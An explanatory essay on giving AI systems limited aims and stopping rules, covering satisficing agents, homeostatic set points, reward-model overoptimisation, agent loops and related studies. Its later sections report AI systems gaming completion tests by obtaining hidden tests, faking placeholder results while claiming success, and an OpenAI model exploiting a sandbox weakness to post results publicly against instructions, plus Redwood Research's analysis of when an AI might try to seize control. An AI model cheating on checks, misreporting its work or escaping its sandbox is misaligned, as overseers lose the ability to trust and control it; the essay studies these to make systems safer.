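These criteria fail because they look only one step ahead, whereas disordering potential counts everything that might follow. But a designer could still leave something out, and an agent that minimised the criteria as hard as possible would exploit the omission. Dima and colleagues therefore make safer-looking actions more likely without making them certain. An action's probability is proportional to exp(−βL), where L is its combined danger score and β sets how strongly the agent avoids danger. With a β of 10, an action with a score of 0.1 is about 7.4 times as likely as one with a score of 0.3.

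The criteria don't stop the agent from passing its work to a maximiser. SatisfIA notes that its design would need a further rule against causing other agents to maximise, but has left that out of scope for now. The target may also be dangerous. An agent that has to make a few trillion paperclips, and no more, could still come into conflict with people. Members of the project answer that a system should refuse such a task, and that the most powerful systems may need people to approve their plans.

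In 2024, SatisfIA described its work as exploratory and without clear conclusions. Dima and colleagues prove that their agent meets its target, but they report no experiment testing whether the safety criteria prevent harm.

### Set points for several needs

Living bodies keep many quantities within narrow limits, including temperature, sodium and energy reserves. Biologists call this homeostasis. Some AI researchers have turned it into an objective with a set point, or preferred value, for each need. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines reward as the reduction of "drives", which measure how far the body is from its set points. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024) gives the formula

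r<sub>t+1</sub> = β(D<sub>t</sub> − D<sub>t+1</sub>),

where D<sub>t</sub> is the distance from the set point at time t and β is a scaling constant.

Suppose β is 1, the set point is ten units of food, and the agent has four. Eating five units cuts its distance to the set point from 6 to 1 and earns a reward of 5. Eating another five takes it to 14 units, which raises the distance to 4 and gives a reward of −3. Over the whole task, the rewards add up to the starting distance minus the final distance. The agent therefore gains nothing by starving itself in order to eat again, because it loses as much reward while starving as it gets back by eating.

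With several needs, the form of the penalty determines how the agent balances them. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) gives a general formula with adjustable exponents. In one common choice, the penalty is the sum of the squared distances:

penalty = Σ<sub>i</sub> (x<sub>i</sub> − s<sub>i</sub>)²,

where x<sub>i</sub> is the present level of need i and s<sub>i</sub> is its set point. Suppose an agent is 8 units short of food and 2 units short of water. One more unit of food lowers the penalty by 64 − 49 = 15, while one more unit of water lowers it by 4 − 1 = 3. If the agent has six units to spend, it spends them all on food, after which it is 2 short of each. The returns diminish as a need comes closer to its set point, so attention shifts to whichever need is furthest away. If the penalty were the plain sum of the distances, every unit would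 be worth 1 and the agent would have no reason to attend to the worse shortage first.

If each need had an uncapped score, a large surplus of food could make up for a lack of water. With set points, the surplus itself counts against the agent. Roland Pihlakas, an independent researcher, has argued since 2017 that objectives of this kind make AI less dangerous. *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) presents simulated environments for testing agents with such objectives, and researchers have since tried language models on similar tasks.

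Pihlakas suggests separating safety objectives from performance objectives and treating safety as a constraint, so that no gain in performance could make up for a loss of safety. The agent could still trade one safety objective against another, though cautiously. The safety objectives need some tolerance, because an agent that can always make safety slightly better, and has to do so before anything else, will never start its job.

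### The effort of getting it exactly right

An agent with a set point may keep working for the same reason as the broom that wanted to be surer of a full cauldron. If its results vary around an average μ with a standard deviation of σ, the expected squared penalty is

(μ − s)² + σ².

Suppose a machine has to deliver 80 litres of water and already delivers 80 on average, with a standard deviation of 5. The expected squared-error penalty is 25, and halving the standard deviation reduces it to 6.25. Penalizing amounts above 80 stops the machine from pouring extra water, but doesn't limit what it does to make the amount exact.

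A machine has less reason to keep refining its result if its target is a range. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) gives each internal variable a preferred range, which can have soft edges so that the penalty rises gradually outside it. If anything from 70 to 90 litres is acceptable, the machine with a standard deviation of 5 litres misses the range about 4.6 per cent of the time, and halving the standard deviation to 2.5 cuts that to about 0.006 per cent. Further precision then gains almost nothing, so a small penalty for effort is enough to make the machine stop. SatisfIA's basic agent has no such reason to be precise, because it only has to get the average right. The designer gives it one by adding a criterion that favours consistent results, although the agent follows that criterion only loosely.

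Measurement error can also make an agent miss its target. Suppose a room is at its set point of 20°C, and the sensor's readings have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5°C. A controller that corrects every reading in full will make the room about half a degree too warm or too cold, when it would have done better to leave the heating alone. An agent that allows for this noise, or acts only outside a range, makes fewer needless corrections. A constant error is harder to detect. If the sensor always reads two degrees low, the agent keeps the room at 22°C while the readings show 20°C.

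### Lunch and the fortress

A commenter on *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, a post by Pihlakas, doubted that having other needs would keep an agent from overdoing one. An agent with enough paperclips is supposed to turn to something else, such as lunch, but a capable agent can do both at once. It can eat lunch while a helper it has built turns the bin of paperclips into an impenetrable fortress. The agent then satisfies every set point but still protects the paperclips to an absurd degree.

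Pihlakas agreed that this could happen, and replied that homeostasis is necessary for alignment but not sufficient. A set point for total energy and material use would penalize the fortress if the agent's measurements included what the helper used. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) makes a related argument for resource caps on a whole economy, since firms that become more efficient tend to produce more instead of using less. An externally enforced cap doesn't depend on the agent's measurements, but it works only if the helper can't find its own resources.

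## Stopping training and sampling in language models before the score misleads

Targets and set points need something that a machine can measure, such as litres of water or degrees of warmth. No instrument measures the quality of a written answer, so developers of language models train a reward model to predict human judgement. People read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and the reward model learns to give that answer a higher score. In the usual formula, the predicted chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is

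1 / (1 + exp(−(r<sub>A</sub> − r<sub>B</sub>))),

where r<sub>A</sub> and r<sub>B</sub> are the two scores. A lead of one point means a 73 per cent chance.

The developer then looks for high-scoring answers, either with best-of-n sampling or with reinforcement learning, which adjusts the language model's weights to make such answers more likely. Either method usually improves the answers at first, but too much optimisation makes them worse while their scores keep rising, a problem called overoptimisation.

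### Why more optimisation helps and then harms

Random errors in the score don't fully explain the fall. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, consider a score that equals true quality plus independent noise. If both are normally distributed, the share of any lead in score that reflects real quality is, on average,

Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise)).

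If quality and noise vary equally, an answer that scores 2 points above average has an expected quality only 1 point above average. A higher score still means higher expected quality, so this kind of noise slows the improvement but never reverses it.

Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mainly from answers unlike those the reward model learned from. If longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the reward model may keep raising the score as answers get longer. As optimisation increases, answers then become fuller at first and eventually much longer than people want.

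### The 2022 experiment

Measuring this effect with people would have required a great many judgements, so Gao and colleagues instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. They had it compare 100,000 pairs of answers, set aside a tenth of the results for testing, and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimised language models from the GPT-3 family against the small reward models and tracked the large one's score.

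They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence from the starting model. If d is the square root of that divergence, the true score followed these curves:

- d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

Here α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how fast the reward model's errors offset that improvement. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then used it to predict results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to the starting model, where its slope is infinite.

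Larger reward models had a smaller β, so quality peaked later and higher. Training on more comparisons also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than guessing. Of the two sizes of language model tested, the larger gained less from optimisation but peaked at almost the same divergence. Reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-n to get similar results, so a divergence limit that suits one method may not suit the other.

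Developers can also train a language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits these methods when GPT-4 judges quality. Correcting for answer length didn't remove the overoptimization.

### Finding the peak in an invented example

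Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25, so that true quality under best-of-n sampling is d(1 − 0.25d). The slope of this curve is 1 − 0.5d, which is zero at d = 2, so quality peaks at a divergence of 4. To find n, the developer can use the standard formula for the divergence of best-of-n, log(n) − (n − 1)/n, which equals 4 at about n = 147. Suppose also that the reward model's average score is simply d:

| Samples (n) | Divergence | Reward model's score (d) | True quality |
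|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 25 | 2.26 | 1.50 | 0.94 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,400 | 6.24 | 2.50 | 0.94 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 15.99 | 4.00 | 0.00 |

The developer doesn't have to find the peak exactly, because anything from 25 to 1,400 samples gives at least 94 per cent of the best quality. In that range, stopping too early is better than stopping too late, since 25 samples take much less computing.

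The formula for divergence is an upper limit, but Beirami and colleagues showed when it is accurate. If no single answer has a probability above one in a million, the formula is off by at most 0.04 at n = 147. If the model can only answer yes or no, with equal probability, the true divergence never exceeds 0.69, however many samples the developer draws.

### The measurement that a stopping rule needs

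A developer who sees only the reward model's scores can't tell where true quality peaks, because the scores rise all the way down the table. A second reward model could give the same scores while true quality followed d(1 − 0.05d). Going from 147 to 60,000 samples would then raise quality from 1.80 to 2.66, whereas in the table it falls from 1.00 to 0.66.

A stopping rule therefore needs an independent measure of quality, such as human ratings of the answers chosen at several values of n. Early stopping in ordinary training uses held-out examples for this. Testing the reward model on more pairs of ordinary answers is less informative, because the errors that matter are in the unusual answers that heavy optimisation selects. Such a test may still be of some use, however, since Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with equal error on held-out comparisons withstand optimisation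 equally well.

The more precisely a developer wants to find the peak, the more ratings they need. If the quality of individual answers has a standard deviation of 1, about 70 ratings at each setting are enough to distinguish an average quality of 1.00 from 0.66. Distinguishing 1.00 from 0.94 takes about 2,000 ratings at each setting.

A stopping rule can also reduce the number of trials needed to measure a model's performance. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a method from the UK AI Security Institute that stops repeating a test question once the estimate is precise or stable enough. In an example with 200 questions and ten rounds, it removed between 57 and 97 per cent of the planned trials without changing the overall conclusions. It samples more cautiously when a model's success rate is close to zero, because rare successes then matter most. Pilditch used the method to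 measure models' performance, not to choose among their answers, but rating quality at different values of n is a similar kind of measurement.

### Setting the limit from the amount of data

More comparisons make a reward model more accurate, so a developer who has them can optimise further before quality falls. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how much further. In their theory, the best possible improvement grows roughly as

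√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on divergence. The two should therefore grow together, with K in proportion to log M. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log M, which supports twice the divergence and about 41 per cent more improvement. The full formula includes a term for how well comparisons carry over from one prompt to another. Nobody knows its value for a real dataset, so the theory describes how to scale a limit but doesn't supply a starting value.

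Aouad and colleagues tested the formula using a reward model of 70 billion parameters as the truth, much smaller reward models as proxies, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √log M accounted for 99.2 per cent of the variation in peak quality, log M for 99.0 per cent and M for only 57.1 per cent. This is strong evidence that the benefit of more data grows slowly, but the results for the first two formulas are too close to show clearly which is better. Tests on the two larger proxies favoured √log M. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the formula with human preferences or with a language model whose weights change during training.

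### A stopping rule with a guarantee

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) designed a stopping rule that doesn't need ratings during training, but the developer must know in advance how far the proxy could differ from the true reward. Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

An agent's behaviour can be described by how often it takes each action in each situation. Every possible behaviour is then a point in a region with flat sides, and a reward function sets the direction in which reward rises fastest. An agent trained on a proxy for the true reward moves in the proxy's direction until it reaches a side, then slides along that side to the next one. If the true reward rises in a different direction, sliding along a side may reduce it.

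Let θ be the largest possible angle between the directions of the proxy and the true reward, and scale the proxy so that moving straight along its direction gains 1 per unit of distance. Training should stop when the gain falls below sin θ, which is 0.5 for θ = 30°. Suppose the proxy gains 1 per unit at first, 0.7 along one side and 0.4 along the next. Along the 0.7 side, the true reward gains at least about 0.25 per unit. Along the 0.4 side, it could lose about 0.11, so training stops at the corner between the two sides.

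In simulations on grids, trees and randomly generated problems, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of experiments. The stopping rule prevented every fall, but it also lost 10 to 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of problem. The rule stops training as soon as any true reward within the angle θ of the proxy reward might fall, even if most of them would keep rising. If the developer sets θ too low, the guarantee no longer holds. Estimating θ takes expert ratings or some other check on true quality, so the developer still needs the independent measurement, but before training instead of during it.

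### Penalties on divergence

Developers more often have the language model maximise its score minus a multiple of its divergence from the starting model. Gao and colleagues found that this penalty made the true score level off sooner but didn't improve it at any given divergence. The penalty was in effect a form of early stopping, though they cautioned that this result may depend on the training settings. Developers still have to choose the multiple, and they can't tell which is right from the score alone.

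Divergence is also an average, so a large change in the probability of a rare answer may barely raise it. If training raises the probability of one answer from one in a million to one in 100, the divergence grows by only about 0.08. If the reward model overrates that answer by 1,000 points, the average score rises by about 10 with no gain in quality. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Thomas Kwa and others showing that a divergence penalty can fail when errors are "heavy-tailed", meaning that they become rarer only slowly as they get larger.

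### Choosing the number of samples

Khalaf and colleagues also studied how to choose n for best-of-n sampling. A simple case shows the problem. Suppose an answer's true quality equals its position in the reward model's ranking, from 0 to 1, except that the top 1 per cent of answers are worthless. The average quality of the best of n is then

n/(n + 1) × 0.99<sup>n+1</sup>.

This is 0.49 with one sample, 0.81 with ten and 0.36 with 100.

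Their method, HedgeTune, finds the peak from a collection of answers that have both a reward model's score and a true score. Best-of-n picks only from the model's ordinary answers, so the developer can calculate the result for any n by giving the high-ranked answers more weight. The true scores can come from a stronger but slower judge, and the developer needs to collect them only once. In the example, though, the result depends entirely on the top 1 per cent of answers, and a collection of 1,000 would contain only about ten of those.

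In one test, Khalaf and colleagues used 60,000 answers to a single prompt and made the proxy misleading for the top 5 per cent. With about 50 or more samples, a softer rule that usually but not always picks a high-scoring answer gave about 10 per cent more true reward than best-of-n. They tuned the rule's softness with HedgeTune.

They also state a theorem that true quality has at most one turning point as n grows, which would make the peak easy to find. The theorem holds if the quality of individual answers turns at most once as their reward model ranking rises, but not in general. Suppose answers have a quality of 1 if they rank between the 80th and 90th percentiles or in the top one in 10,000, and 0 otherwise. Average quality is 0.10 with one sample, 0.27 with six, 0.01 with 50 and almost 1 with 100,000. A search that stopped at the first peak would end at six samples.

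*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) constructs a bad case in which the loss from best-of-n sampling is at least about 0.17 × ε × √n, where ε measures the reward model's error. Quadrupling the number of samples doubles this minimum loss. The loss also depends on the score, so correcting the score can help. *From Curiosity to Caution* reports that on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the accuracy of ordinary best-of-n rose and then fell as the number of samples grew. With the paper's penalty for unusual answers, accuracy kept improving.

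### Stopping at the first good answer

A program can decide when to stop sampling as the scores come in. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi, 2025) treats each answer as one of Weitzman's boxes, with a cost to open it. The program stops when the best score so far passes the reservation price. The distribution of scores is unknown, so the program works from a deliberately high estimate of the reservation price, based on the answers so far. Typical scores also differ greatly between prompts, so the program compares each score with an estimate of the 99th percentile for that prompt. In tests on two sets of prompts, the method matched the reward of best-of-n with 15 to 35 per cent fewer answers. *BEACON* (2025) proposes a similar method that stops sooner when the first few scores are close together.

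These methods save computation but don't guard against overoptimisation, because they rely on the reward model's score. They can draw fewer answers while selecting just as strictly. A program that accepts the first answer above the 99th percentile picks from the top 1 per cent, as a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would, whether it finds that answer on the third draw or the three-hundredth. It would therefore accept only worthless answers in the example where the top 1 per cent are worthless.

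With a threshold at the 80th percentile, the same program accepts answers with an average quality of 0.85 and needs five draws on average. Best-of-n never does better than 0.81 in that example, however many samples it draws. A moderate threshold does better because the program rarely accepts answers from the small region where the score is badly wrong. But the developer needs true scores for some of the highest-ranked answers to know that the 80th percentile is better than the 99th.

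### Maximising one score while others pass

Good answers have to meet several standards at once. In *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025), a paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, Chehade, Ghosal and colleagues propose maximising one reward while the others only have to pass a threshold. They cite Simon and call this "satisficing alignment". Their method, SITAlign, works while the model is writing and doesn't change its weights. For each token (a word or part of a word), it follows these steps:

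1. Take ten candidates for the next token from the language model.
2. Complete the answer from each candidate, and use the results to estimate the final reward on every criterion.
3. Give each secondary criterion a weight, which is zero if the criterion passes its threshold with room to spare.
4. Pick a token at random, favouring those with a high weighted total and those the model would normally choose.

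To choose a threshold for harmlessness, Chehade and colleagues generated 20 answers to each prompt in a set and scored them with a reward model whose scores ran from −36 to 0. GPT-4 judged more than 90 per cent of the answers that scored −12 or higher to be harmless, so they suggested −12 as the threshold. In the main experiments, they set each threshold so that half the time GPT-4 rated the answers at least as good as a baseline model's on the secondary criterion. This again gave −12 for harmlessness, and it gave −0.5 for humour.

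| Dataset | Reward to maximise | Reward with a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
| Anthropic-HH | Helpfulness | Humour |
| Summarize-from-Feedback | Summary quality | Faithfulness |

The SITAlign paper compared its method with one that maximises a weighted sum of the rewards. SITAlign's rate of wins and ties on helpfulness was 22.3 per cent better on PKU-SafeRLHF and about 10 per cent better on Anthropic-HH. The weighted sum did better on the secondary rewards, as expected, since SITAlign doesn't try to raise those beyond their thresholds. Raising the harmlessness threshold made answers less helpful, and beyond a certain point it hardly made them any more harmless.

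The thresholds apply to expected rewards, so individual answers can fall below them. If half the possible answers score −2 on harmlessness and half score −22, the average is −12, which meets the threshold. GPT-4 both helped set the thresholds and judged the results, so the experiments can't reveal mistakes it makes consistently.

SITAlign still maximises one quantity, helpfulness minus a penalty on divergence, so it is open to the same overoptimisation as any other method that maximises a score. It removes the pressure to raise harmlessness once that criterion passes its threshold, but the search for helpful answers may favour harmful ones that score well on helpfulness and pass the threshold because the harmlessness model overrates them. Chehade and colleagues leave open whether their approach reduces overoptimisation.

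### Limited training and limited aims

A model has limited aims if it has no reason to do more once a task is finished. Stopping training before quality falls doesn't necessarily produce such a model, because the stopping rule is part of the training program and the network may contain nothing that corresponds to it.

Stopping sampling or training early does not necessarily produce a model that stops at good enough. Best-of-n sampling never changes the model's weights, so any aims the model has are the same after 147 samples as after 60,000. Reinforcement learning does change the weights, but a short run could still produce an agent that pursues a goal without limit, and a long run on tasks with definite ends could produce one that reliably stops.

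A small divergence doesn't rule out a large change in aims either. Gao and colleagues warn that very small but well-targeted changes to a model could alter its behaviour substantially while keeping the divergence small. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 gives the model a chance to acquire resources, and training produces a divergence of 10 on those prompts. If nothing else changes, the average over all prompts is 0.001, compared with 4 at the peak in the worked example.

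Still, early stopping might help limit a model's aims in some cases. If the starting model imitates people who stop working when a job is done, less training leaves more of that habit in place. The benefit also depends on whether the habit carries over to tasks that people have never done.

Gao, Karwowski, Aouad and their colleagues measured reward, not whether a system keeps working after finishing a task. To see how the two are related, researchers could save copies of a model at several points in one training run and give each copy unfamiliar tasks that have a clear end but leave room for more work. If later copies kept working past the end more often, that would be some evidence that longer training weakens the tendency to stop. An early copy might stop only because it can't come up with more to do, so the extra work should be something every copy can do when asked.

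Researchers would also have to separate the effect of how long a model trains from the effect of what it trains on. They could train some models on tasks that keep rewarding more output and others on tasks that reward only a finished job, and stop both groups at the same range of divergences. If overrunning depended on the kind of task rather than the divergence, early stopping would not explain why a model stopped. If models that had trained less overran less in both groups, and still did when given better tools and more time, the case for a link would be much stronger.

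## Giving AI agents a point at which to stop, and testing that they do

Most agents are language models inside a loop of ordinary code. A developer who can't wait for research on which kind of training makes a model stop can write stopping rules into that code, whatever the model's aims are.

### The loop around the model

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, both publish toolkits for building agents. OpenAI's *Running agents* describes a program that keeps looping until it reaches "a real stopping point". At each turn, the program sends the model the task and a record of everything so far. If the model asks for a tool, such as a command to run or a file to edit, the program runs it, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. If the model replies without asking for a tool, the loop ends. With a budget added, the loop looks roughly like this:

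```
record = task
turns = 0
while turns < 50 and spending < $5:
    reply = model(record)
    if reply asks for no tools:
        halt and return the reply
    run the tools and add the results to record
    turns = turns + 1
halt and report that the budget ran out
```

In an example from Anthropic, Claude edits a file to fix a bug and reruns three tests, which pass. It then reports that it has fixed the bug and that all three tests pass. The loop ends because this message contains no tool request. The loop would also have ended if Claude had written the same message without running the tests.

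A developer can add a completion test to check whether the task is done, rather than relying on the model's output to indicate this. When the model stops calling tools, the program runs the test. If the test fails, the program adds the failure to the record and calls the model again. A person can also interrupt the run, and OpenAI's toolkit can pause it for a person's approval.

| What ends the run | Who judges | What is certain afterwards |
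|---|---|---|
| The model replies without asking for a tool | The model | The model has written a final answer |
| A completion test passes | The test's code, or a second model | The result passes that test |
| A budget runs out | A counter in the loop | The model gets no more turns |
| A person interrupts | The person | The model gets no more turns unless someone resumes the run |

Only a completion test gives any assurance about the work. Sending failed work back to the model weakens that assurance, because each new attempt gives a wrong solution another chance to pass by luck.

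A budget ends the loop without anyone having to judge the work, provided that every call to the model and every tool eventually returns. Anthropic recommends setting one by default for agents in commercial use. Without limits, its loop runs until Claude finishes by itself, which can take a long time for an open-ended request like "improve this codebase". But a budget may end a run at a bad moment. In the example with the three tests, a limit of two turns would have stopped Claude before it edited the file.

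A budget also counts only what goes through the loop. Suppose an agent starts a background program that rents computers by the hour. When the loop reaches its $5 limit, the model gets no more turns, but the program keeps running and adding to the bill. The same problem arises when a person presses stop, unless that also shuts down everything the agent has started.

### Stopping too early

An agent may stop before it has finished because it misjudges its work or gives up. *BixBench3* (2026) tested agents on computational biology tasks the size of a research study. A language model read each attempt and tagged it with up to ten kinds of failure. Premature stopping was about twice as common in the lowest-scoring attempts as in all attempts, and getting stuck in a loop of retries was about 2.2 times as common. Of the 65 attempts in the highest-scoring group, one stopped too early and none got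 stuck. Hard tasks may cause both low scores and early stopping, so these figures don't show how much a better stopping rule would help.

Sometimes an agent stops early but claims to have finished. A developer can detect this by comparing the agent's final message with the files it leaves behind. In *BixBench3*, made-up or placeholder outputs were more common among the lowest-scoring attempts. An agent that fills a results table with placeholders will pass a completion test that checks only whether the table exists.

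*HarnessBank* (2026) tried to repair faults like these by changing the code around a model rather than the model itself. Two faults recurred. In one, the model gave its final answer too early or without checking it, and the repair made it check first. In the other, the model reasoned until it used up its allowance and returned nothing, and the repair switched off the long reasoning, but only after such a failure. In five subject areas, a single fault accounted for 49 to 88 per cent of failures.

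On coding problems, neither a reasoning budget 16 times as large nor turning reasoning off from the start produced the same gain. So a larger budget doesn't always help an agent that overruns its budget.

### Passing the test without doing the task

An agent can also reach its threshold by exploiting the completion test. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did this so often that METR couldn't reliably measure the model's time horizon. A model with a time horizon of ten hours succeeds half the time on tasks that take skilled people ten hours, however long the model itself runs.

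METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In some runs, GPT-5.6 Sol got hold of hidden tests or a hidden answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The measured time horizon depended mostly on how METR scored those runs:

| How METR scored cheating | Time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
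|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the tasks' reliable range |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks that mattered most to the estimate. METR also thinks the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, although METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

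A completion test that checks only the result would have passed many of these runs, and the agent would have halted at the threshold as intended. A model that cheats on a test and then stops may well have a limited aim, but not the one the developer intended. To catch this, the developer has to examine how the agent got its result or keep a second test that the agent can't access.

### Going past the task or its permissions

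Some agents keep working after they have done the task. *SimulCost* (2026) has language models choose settings for physics simulations, such as how fine a grid to use, and counts every attempt against them. Experts who read the models' reasoning found that some got a converged result early but kept searching for the "optimal solution", although their instructions said that every attempt would count against them. Others accepted a result as soon as it converged, without checking for other signs of trouble.

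Suppose the first adequate simulation uses 10 units, and the agent then makes four more attempts that use 8 units each. It finds a setting that uses less per run, but it has used 42 units in total instead of 10. The extra search would be worthwhile if somebody planned to use the setting a thousand times, so whoever instructs the agent should tell it whether that is the plan.

Overruns are more serious when an agent meets a barrier and looks for a way around it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. When earlier models reached the limits of their sandbox, the closed environment they ran in, they stopped and returned to the user. The new model often kept trying. In one case, it was told to share its results only within the company, but the benchmark's instructions were to post them on a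 public website. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then posted them there.

OpenAI paused access to the model and wrote new tests based on the incidents. It had found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, so it trained the new model to remember them better. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole run, because a series of steps that each look acceptable can lead to something nobody would approve. The monitor can pause the run and alert the user. This stopping rule depends on what the agent is doing, so it can halt a run before the agent has finished the task or used up its budget.

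OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations with the new safeguards, which caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. OpenAI judged the actions they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access, and several weeks later had seen no serious attempt to get round the safeguards. These are OpenAI's own judgements, and it gives no figures for the replay.

The incident doesn't prove that the model had an unlimited goal. Posting results has a definite end, and the model had conflicting instructions about where to post them. An agent with a small task can still go to great lengths to finish it, as the broom did with the cauldron. It would have been better evidence of an unlimited goal if the model had kept going after the results were online.

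The earlier models' restraint is also hard to interpret. OpenAI calls them less persistent, but they failed to find a weakness in the sandbox. They might have kept going if one had been easier to find.

### Language models that lose track of a set point

Real incidents involve complicated tasks and conflicting instructions. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, tested language models on something much simpler. At each step, the model reads a few numbers and answers with one or two of its own. There were four tasks:

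- keep one quantity near a set point while random changes push it up and down
- do the same for two quantities that don't affect each other
- divide a limited amount between two goods, each of which brings diminishing returns
- harvest food from a supply that grows back

They gave each task to two models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, for ten runs of 100 steps. After each step, the model also saw its reward, which fell if a quantity went too far above its set point.

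Both models mostly managed the task with one quantity. With two, they often did well for a while and then took far too much of one quantity while neglecting the other. In one run, GPT-4o mini was 301 units above the second set point after 30 steps. It then added 15, 20 and 25 units over the next three steps. It carried on like this with a few interruptions, and at step 99 it added 325 units, which took it to 10,984 above the set point.

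On the task with diminishing returns, both models often gave everything to one good. Claude 3.5 Haiku had ten units to divide at each step, and in one run it gave all of them to the first good from the eleventh step onwards, ending with totals of 1,076 and 154. If each good were worth the square root of its total, these totals would be worth about 9 per cent less than an equal split. A hint to balance the goods helped a great deal, but some runs still failed. On the harvesting task, one model took too little and the other too much, though neither used up the supply.

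Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest four explanations:

- The model copies the pattern of its own recent answers instead of following the instructions.
- It falls back on maximising when it is confused, because reinforcement learning usually rewards more of whatever it measures.
- It has trouble keeping two objectives in view, perhaps because its training added rewards together without diminishing returns.
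- Long repetition shifts its internal state towards more erratic behaviour, somewhat like stress or boredom in people.

The run with ever larger additions fits copying better than maximising. A model maximising the second quantity could have asked for 325 units straight away, but this one continued a sequence that rose by five. Copying also explains a harvesting run where GPT-4o mini repeated the amounts 2, 3 and 4 in turn. Giving all ten units to one good fits either explanation, since a model that copies its last answer will keep giving ten.

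But a model that copies its own answers should also have trouble when it has only one quantity to manage, and both models mostly succeeded at that task. In a revised abstract, *BioBlue* favours the copying explanation but leaves open why the failures occur only with several objectives. Researchers could test for copying by hiding the model's earlier answers and showing it only the current levels. Copying would be the likely cause if the failures disappeared, while maximising would be more plausible if the model still took too much.

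*Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* (Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta) cites research by Anthropic, which found that a pattern of activity corresponding to desperation helped cause a language model to cheat when it repeatedly failed software tests. If that holds for other models, a completion test that an agent keeps failing could encourage it to cheat.

*BioBlue* shows selected runs and gives no total scores. Pihlakas and colleagues explain that averages would hide the failures, because the failures start at different steps and can affect either quantity. A count of failed runs would avoid this problem, and readers need one to know how common the failures were, since some runs went well to the end.

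Both models date from 2024 and were small for their time, so the results may not apply to the agents of 2026. Each experiment needs only about 250 to 300 lines of Python, and the code is public, but nobody seems to have published an independent replication with newer models. The closest related result comes from Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench*, which Pihlakas and colleagues also cite. Every model had some runs in which its management of a simulated vending-machine business broke down. These failures were not clearly connected to running out of memory for the conversation.

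### Giving an AI what it wants, up to a point

If an agent works past its stopping point because it wants something the task doesn't provide, its developers could provide it. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposes doing this for unintended preferences that are easy to satisfy. The best candidate is a preference for high scores from whatever grades the AI's work, since developers can give high scores with almost no effort.

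Developers would have to find out how much is enough. Redwood Research suggests measuring it through the AI's choices:

1. Take a task like those the AI will do in use, and fix a neutral outcome, such as an average reward.
2. Choose a fraction close to 1, such as 0.99.
3. Offer the AI a choice between a certain payment S and a gamble. The gamble gives it a 0.99 chance of the cheap thing it wants most, and otherwise the neutral outcome.
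4. Change S until the AI is roughly indifferent between the two.
5. Repeat this for other kinds of task, because S may differ between them.

The AI then receives S after each task unless developers catch it undermining their control. It may also get a bonus for good work.

If the neutral outcome is worth 0 to the AI and the best cheap outcome is worth 1, then S is worth 0.99. Suppose the AI could try to seize control in order to get the best cheap outcome for itself, and would get the neutral outcome if it failed. Trying is worthwhile only if

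p > 0.99 × c,

where p is its chance of success and c is its confidence that the developers will pay. With c = 0.9, it needs a chance of success above 89 per cent. If it thinks the developers are as likely as not to break their promise, it needs only about 50 per cent.

The calculation changes if the AI also has an ambitious goal that no small reward can satisfy. If seizing control would give it another 10 units of value, trying becomes worthwhile when 11p > 0.99c. With c = 0.9, the chance of success only has to exceed about 8 per cent. Redwood Research accepts that meeting such an AI's easily satisfied preferences might make things worse, because the ambitious goal would then have more influence over what it does.

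The proposal should help most with an AI that largely wants to be useful and can't yet overpower its developers, but does careless safety research because it cares too much about its score. Redwood Research compares such an AI to a hungry dog that works hard for food while the trainer is watching, but is less reliable out of sight or near a spilled bag of food. People often can't check safety research closely, so an AI that already has its reward may do this research better.

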